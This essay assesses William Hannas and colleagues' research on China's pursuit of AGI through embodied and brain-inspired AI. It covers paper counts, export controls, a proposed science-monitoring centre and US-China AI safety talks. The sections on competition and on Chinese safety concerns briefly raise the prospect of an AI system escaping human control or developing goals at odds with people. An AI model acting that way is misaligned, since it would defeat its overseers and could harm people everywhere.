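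Hannas and colleagues also expect the system to spread across China if it succeeds. Their better argument is that Chinese officials often test technology locally before adopting it nationally, and have used Wuhan for this at least twice before. They also quote Wuhan AI Research's aim of "serving the whole country", which is weaker evidence because it is the institute's own slogan.

### Robots and simulated worlds

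In December 2025 Hannas and colleagues extended the argument from one city to the whole country. They asked how Chinese scientists and officials approach embodied AI, and whether those groups see it as a path to AGI as well as a source of useful robots. Much of their evidence comes from a policy timeline, which ends with the party's Central Committee naming embodied intelligence among the technologies to develop faster.

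An earlier entry is a guide to grading embodied intelligence that China's National Library of Standards issued in October 2024. Its top grade, "G5", is AGI. Most of the other entries concern robots, chips, factories and industrial parks, which a government might want whether or not they lead to AGI.

The team also counted papers from January 2022 to September 2025 with a Chinese affiliation and a term such as "embodied AI" in the title or abstract. After a brief rise in early 2023, the number of papers grew continuously from the middle of that year and spiked in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University led with 43 papers, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17.

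The top twelve institutions add up to only 199 papers in almost four years. The authors removed duplicate counts, but they don't explain whether a paper written jointly by two universities still counts for both, which would make the number of separate papers even lower. But the search would miss any paper on robot learning that didn't use the word "embodied". Some of the growth may also come from researchers adopting a fashionable label, as some institutes did with "brain-inspired" in 2016. The counts show that the term became popular, but they are a poor measure of how much robotics research China does.

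The companies and data centres provide more direct evidence of investment. Beijing's Haidian district alone has 297 embodied AI companies. A Shanghai centre aimed to collect 10 million records of physical data by the end of 2025, and the company AgiBot runs a data "megafactory" with more than 100 robots that people operate by hand. Companies are therefore paying people to produce data one movement at a time, which qualifies the authors' claim that embodied AI has an advantage because only the size and variety of the universe limit its data.

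Many of these robots also depend on LLMs or similar models. In its 2023 guidance on humanoid robots, the industry ministry called for a robot "brain" based on large AI models. The robot maker UBTECH built its network for coordinating humanoids partly on a DeepSeek LLM. Chinese embodied AI therefore largely extends LLMs into the physical world.

### Testing the argument

Across these reports, the argument that China might reach AGI by another route has four steps:

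1. LLMs lack grounding, because they learn from descriptions of the world and not from acting in it.
2. AGI requires grounding.
3. Chinese institutions are investing in grounded AI.
4. China may therefore reach AGI in a way that American companies are neglecting.

The first step is true of a model that has learned only from text, but less true of current systems, which developers also train on images and use as agents. A coding agent, for example, runs its program and uses the errors to revise it. Hannas and colleagues might reply that this isn't contact with the physical world, but the Wuhan simulator doesn't provide that either, since its virtual city is also a human-made description. The simulator can supply what LLMs lack only if feedback from a virtual environment counts as grounding, and in that case LLM agents already have some of it.

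Later events have weakened the second step most. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that LLMs have no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that there was "no theoretical basis" for believing one would emerge. They thought the models' vast memory for text had hidden this weakness, and that methods like those behind OpenAI's o1, which prompt a model to work through a problem in stages, had brought improvements without solving it. Since then, LLM-based systems have proved major open conjectures and completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Memory of training text can't explain those proofs, because nobody had written them before. At least in mathematics and programming, the claim that LLMs are poor at reasoning no longer holds.

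The newer systems learn by trial and error and use outside tools, so they are more than text predictors. The same report suggested that a network of specialised modules would be more like a brain than an LLM alone. These points are a reasonable defence of the thesis, but they make it less distinctive, since American companies have been building such systems too.

A system that can prove a theorem may still be unable to clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. Whether this matters for AGI depends on the definition. The Wuhan report defines AGI by "most cognitive operations", a standard a system might meet without a body. The case for embodiment is stronger if AGI must also be able to do physical work.

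The third step is well supported if it means only that the investment is real. None of the reports compares China's spending on embodied or brain-inspired AI with its spending on LLMs, or with other countries' spending on the same research. China's strongest models are LLMs, and DeepSeek, whose success Hannas and colleagues discuss at the start of the Wuhan report, says its aim is AGI.

The scientists' statements also deserve some skepticism, because a director of a brain or robotics institute who says that LLMs aren't enough is also making a case for funding the institute. This doesn't make the director wrong, and the concern applies less to an LLM developer like Tang. The view also isn't peculiar to China. The December 2025 report cites a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, whose authors include the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, that argues for building AI with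 the perceptual and motor abilities of animals.

Hannas and colleagues conclude only that China "may" reach AGI another way, which nobody can rule out. To make this seem more likely, they cite solar panels, where state support helped China make at least 75 percent of the world's supply. But engineers already knew that solar panels worked, and China made them better and more cheaply. No one has yet shown that embodied or brain-inspired AI can produce general intelligence, so money and patience may not be enough.

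Hannas and colleagues concede much of this in the December 2025 report. They write that embodiment won't lead to AGI automatically and that the research may simply give China more capable robots. They also say it is hard to establish how well Chinese developers have transferred skills from simulations to real settings. Better evidence on that would help to show whether the robots are learning general skills or only the tasks their developers trained them on.

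## What the research implies for AI competition and risk

Hannas and Chang brought their two theses together in *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*, the volume they edited for Routledge. Its fifteen chapters start with state plans, companies and foreign support, then cover neuroscience, biology, quantum computing, the military, influence operations and surveillance. The last part covers hazards and safety. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, wrote its chapter on AI safeguards, which covers views inside and outside China. Hannas and Chang wrote the chapters before and after hers. The second, on measuring risk and monitoring development, closes the book.

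In Kuo's July 2024 interview for The Diplomat, *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, Hannas was unsure that anyone could quantify the risk from Chinese AI. Monitoring seemed more practical to him, because China has monitored foreign science for decades and its methods can be copied.

The publisher prints six warm endorsements of the book. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and one of the six came from Didi Kirsten Tatlow, Hannas's co-editor on an earlier collection. Independent reviews are hard to find, so it is difficult to say how other specialists received the book.

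### From the evidence to the advice

Hannas argues that China seeks AGI as a matter of state policy. In his account, it has several possible routes to AGI and uses foreign technology to help fill gaps in its own research, while people outside the country see little of this. He and his colleagues therefore conclude that the United States and its allies should monitor Chinese AI on a much larger scale, test Chinese developers' claims, and consider approaches other than building bigger LLMs.

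The call to monitor China's AI development is the best supported part of the argument because it depends least on the other claims. In December 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that a few analysts who read Chinese, plus some goodwill visits, give only a "fractional view" of the country's progress. A reader who doubts that China is close to AGI, or even trying very hard to reach it, has as much reason to want better information as one who is alarmed.

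The advice to pursue other routes needs more support, since nobody has shown that those routes lead to AGI. It can still make sense as a hedge, because a government can afford to put a little money into several unlikely methods if one of them might matter a great deal. Hannas told *Newsweek*, in remarks that CSET reprinted, that billions more for data centres would not be enough. But the December report doesn't suggest which methods to try first or how much to spend, and the hedge is hard to judge without knowing its cost.

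Hannas and his colleagues reject two positions common in Washington. One comes from some advocates of faster AGI research, who cite China's programmes as a reason to spend more on large models. Hannas and his colleagues object that these advocates confuse winning with scaling and neglect other approaches, such as those based on neuroscience.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, criticised the American focus on AGI. They praised China for spreading AI through its society and think American companies should care about applications too. A CSET commentary agrees that the focus on LLMs is too narrow, but argues that China is pursuing AGI as well as applications, partly because many of its scientists expect AI to become more general by working in the physical world.

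### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke dispute the premise, arguing in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They said that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, that most influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent, and that there was no sign of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

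Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University goes further in a book on Chinese AI strategy, arguing that economic priorities drive the policy more than security does and that the leadership has no unified plan. Forsyth, in *Book Review*, found Zeng persuasive on the variety of Chinese policies but less so on their lack of unity.

Some of this dispute is about the word "race". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that Chinese advisers see current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. Hannas reports much the same opinion and sees it as the reason China is trying other routes. A state can fund several lines of research that might lead to AGI without treating it as urgent, and most of the public evidence fits that description. Showing that Beijing gives AGI priority over ordinary economic uses of AI would require budget figures, which neither side has.

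Hannas's reply also concerns translation. In a later Diplomat interview with Kuo, he and Chang said that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as "AGI". Chinese documents often print "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. Hannas and Chang concluded that both countries are talking about the "same endgame".

Beijing's 2023 measures suggest that officials may use the term "AGI" more loosely than researchers do. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a Chinese policy text that calls for exploring pathways to AGI. This supports Hannas, though "explore" is weak wording for a national goal.

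The companies' aims are less ambiguous. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as a very plain idea. Parts of Chinese industry may therefore be racing even if the government isn't. But they are relying largely on LLMs, an approach Hannas thinks Americans overrate.

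### Export controls and open models

American policy has mostly tried to slow this competition by restricting advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy to beliefs that spread in Washington after ChatGPT's release, namely that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate. Chips were the obvious target because training large models takes many of them.

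The controls have had some effect. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School said that American policy had slowed the leading Chinese LLM developers but might harm US interests in the long run.

If Hannas is right about alternative routes, chip controls protect less than their supporters hope, because a method that learns from small amounts of data may need fewer chips. The controls may push Chinese scientists towards such methods, and they also give those scientists a motive to exaggerate the methods' promise. An essay from the American think tank CFR describes a growing, "if self-serving", Chinese case against LLMs. But the controls still affect embodied AI. Many Chinese robots run on large models, and in its 2025 action plan Beijing calls for high-performance chips made in China.

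Controls work even less well on models that anyone can download. According to CSET, when Reuters asked Hannas about Chinese systems built on open American models, he doubted that the United States could keep China "out of the cookie jar". He was surely right about models already released, since a company can't recall copies. A company can decline to publish its next model, but that would do some harm to the outside researchers and small businesses that use open models.

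By 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the standard for open models, so American developers could also learn from Chinese ones. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models won't stay freely downloadable. If so, foreigners will find it harder to test Chinese claims, and Hannas's case for organised monitoring will get stronger.

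### A national centre for reading foreign science

The main institution Hannas wants is a National Science and Technology Analysis Center. In *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues propose an independent body like the National Science Foundation, outside the intelligence agencies. It would read openly published research from around the world, compare it with American work, detect unwanted transfers, and advise on research funding and foreign partnerships.

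They want it outside the intelligence agencies because the law that governs those agencies restricts what they can share with companies and universities and makes it harder for them to compare foreign abilities with American ones. The agencies also favour secrets when they allocate money. The American share of world research spending has fallen from more than two-thirds in 1960 to under a third, so there is much more foreign work worth reading.

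The memo puts China's own staff of collectors and analysts at over 60,000. An American centre would need far fewer people, but the memo gives no budget or headcount for one. The centre's largest expense would probably be technical experts who read Chinese, who are scarce. It would also be tempted to exaggerate, because a body that exists to warn of foreign progress gets more money when the progress looks frightening. Publishing its translations and failed forecasts would help it resist that temptation.

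SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded, has made similar proposals, calling for a dedicated open-source agency and a centre for economic and technological intelligence. SCSP and Hannas agree on the need for closer monitoring, even though they interpret China's aims differently.

### Other remedies

The 2019 report on AI transfers offered five options, which CSET listed in its announcement. The assessments in the table are rough.

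| Option | What it could achieve | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data on AI-related transfers | Show which channels carry valuable technology | Skilled staff, and harm to people wrongly listed |
| Set general standards for judging transfers | Make decisions more consistent | Little money, but hard to agree on without a measure of gains and losses |
| Explain US concerns to the technology sector | Help companies and laboratories to spot bad deals | Low, though a company short of cash may take the deal anyway |
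| Encourage AI-skilled people to immigrate | Add researchers to American teams | Visa places, some screening and a political fight |
| Expand the US science and technology base | Make each loss matter less | By far the highest, with results only after years |

Hannas gave senators an example of how better data could help. His team was reviewing bids for a large government contract and had cut some 200 bidders to a dozen. He happened to recognise that a professor promoted by one top-ranked company belonged to a Chinese talent programme, and the team set the funding cutoff just above that company. Hannas argued that such checks should be systematic instead of depending on luck. The example also shows a risk, because by his account the company lost its place over an association, with no finding of wrongdoing. A shared list would need a way for people to see and contest their entries.

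Skilled immigration is the most interesting of the five options because it treats foreign scientists as an asset. The CSET (2019) report called the value of Chinese AI students to the United States a "mixed bag" and recommended flexible measures. Zwetsloot, also writing for CSET, argues that restrictions on Chinese talent will generally fail if the United States acts alone, and recommends immigration reform alongside defensive steps. Hannas's work on scientists who help China from abroad suggests that attracting them to America doesn't end technology transfer, although American laboratories do benefit from their most productive years.

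In his oral testimony in July 2025, Hannas listed five measures, none of them about immigration: share data on transfer practices with companies and universities, give clear legal guidance, make members of certain groups register as foreign agents, require recipients of federal money to report their contacts with China and travel there, and place people friendly to the United States inside China's transfer network. The last measure might yield good intelligence, but it would also give members of ordinary associations reason to suspect each other.

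Registration is the measure most likely to go wrong. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or certain other work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. In 2019 Hannas and Chang wrote that some associations might fall under the Act, judging by their charters and behaviour. By 2025 Hannas wanted members of overseas support guilds and talent programmes to register, along with other "united front operatives", meaning people who serve the Communist Party's effort to win influence outside its ranks. When a senator asked about this, he said that they clearly were foreign agents, then that the government still needed data to determine who they were. Membership alone is a poor test, because the Act covers what a person does at a foreign principal's request or direction and exempts genuine academic and scientific work.

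Hannas also told the senators that rebuilding American research and industry was "the only sure way out". Sujai Shivakumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another witness, agreed that no country can win by defence alone. Senator Edward Markey pointed out that the Trump administration was doing the opposite, with cuts he put at 57 percent for the National Science Foundation. Most of Hannas's defensive measures are minor compared with cuts of that size.

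Asked about trade, Hannas recommended a common front with allies, and noted that the 2013 book had appeared in Japanese and Korean because both countries have the same problem. In *Untangling the Web*, Imbrie and Fedasiuk sensibly limit this idea, arguing that allies should counter particular methods and protect particular technologies rather than try to deny China everything. Even under a narrow agreement, allied companies would lose sales and be exposed to Chinese retaliation. But without one, a Chinese buyer refused by an American company can try a Japanese or German one.

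### Competition, political control and unsafe AI

In the 2024 interview, Hannas's concerns included military uses of AI, influence operations, more efficient production and control of technical standards. These are mostly fears of being out-competed, and they don't depend on AGI. Cheap, capable factory robots could give China a large industrial advantage even if they could do nothing else. Hannas told senators that China excels at bringing inventions to market, and suggested learning from its commercialisation centres, which range from two-person storefronts to large complexes.

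Hannas worried most that China's rulers would use AI to stay in power "under the guise of 'safety'" and socialist values, which he thought they would probably do. The Wuhan project is the clearest example, since Hannas and colleagues expect it to help the state supervise social activities and reinforce its ideology. Better alignment, meaning AI that more reliably follows the values its developers choose, wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because an official may refuse an order that a perfectly obedient system would carry out. Outsiders can document such systems and avoid buying them, but they have little say in how Beijing governs.

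Unsafe AGI is a different danger, because a system that escapes human control could harm people everywhere, whichever country built it. Hannas pays it much less attention. In the same interview, he noted that predictions about AI range from paradise to human extinction, then assumed "some middle ground", which was a convenient way to turn to China. The list he gave next omits loss of control, the risk for which a race matters most.

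Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that the biggest downside of a race is "reckless development", as each side skimps on safety to stay ahead. He thought engineers at Western companies worry more about each other than about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that American companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

Hannas's warnings can intensify AI competition, whatever he intends. A lobbyist can quote the finding that China has a credible, state-backed effort to reach AGI and leave out the advice about monitoring. Hannas told *Newsweek* that the United States needed to work "quickly and smartly". Funding more routes to AGI also means more kinds of systems to make safe, and safety methods developed for LLMs may not work on a brain-like network or a robot that sets its own goals.

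Good monitoring could instead reduce haste. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many in Washington had feared. Accurate information about Chinese AI might likewise show that China is further behind than rumour suggests, which would remove an excuse for cutting corners, though it might also show that China is further ahead. For Hannas's research to reduce haste, he and others would have to report Chinese failures and delays as prominently as new plans.

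### Chinese safety concerns and the talks with Washington

In 2024 Hannas said that Chinese scientists had fewer qualms than Western ones about a future dominated by AGI. Official language has since become more cautious. In mid-November 2026 the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

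The essay complicates both sides of the argument about an AI race. It suggests that people close to the party leadership take very advanced AI seriously, as Hannas has long said. It also makes it harder to dismiss Chinese talk of safety as only a cover for political control, though the party can want both safety and control.

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* refers to a formal dialogue between the two governments and an emergency channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, since neither wants to mistake an AI accident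 for an attack.

Limits on AI development would be harder to agree on, because each government would want to know whether the other was complying. A RAND strategy paper, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends that the United States keep its options open, develop the ability to track frontier AI at home and abroad, and build technology to verify possible agreements. Hannas's centre could do part of that work, since its analysts could notice a new institute, a change in funding or a group of scientists who suddenly stop publishing. They couldn't detect a secret training run, so an agreement to limit training runs would also need inspections or some technical means of tracking chips.
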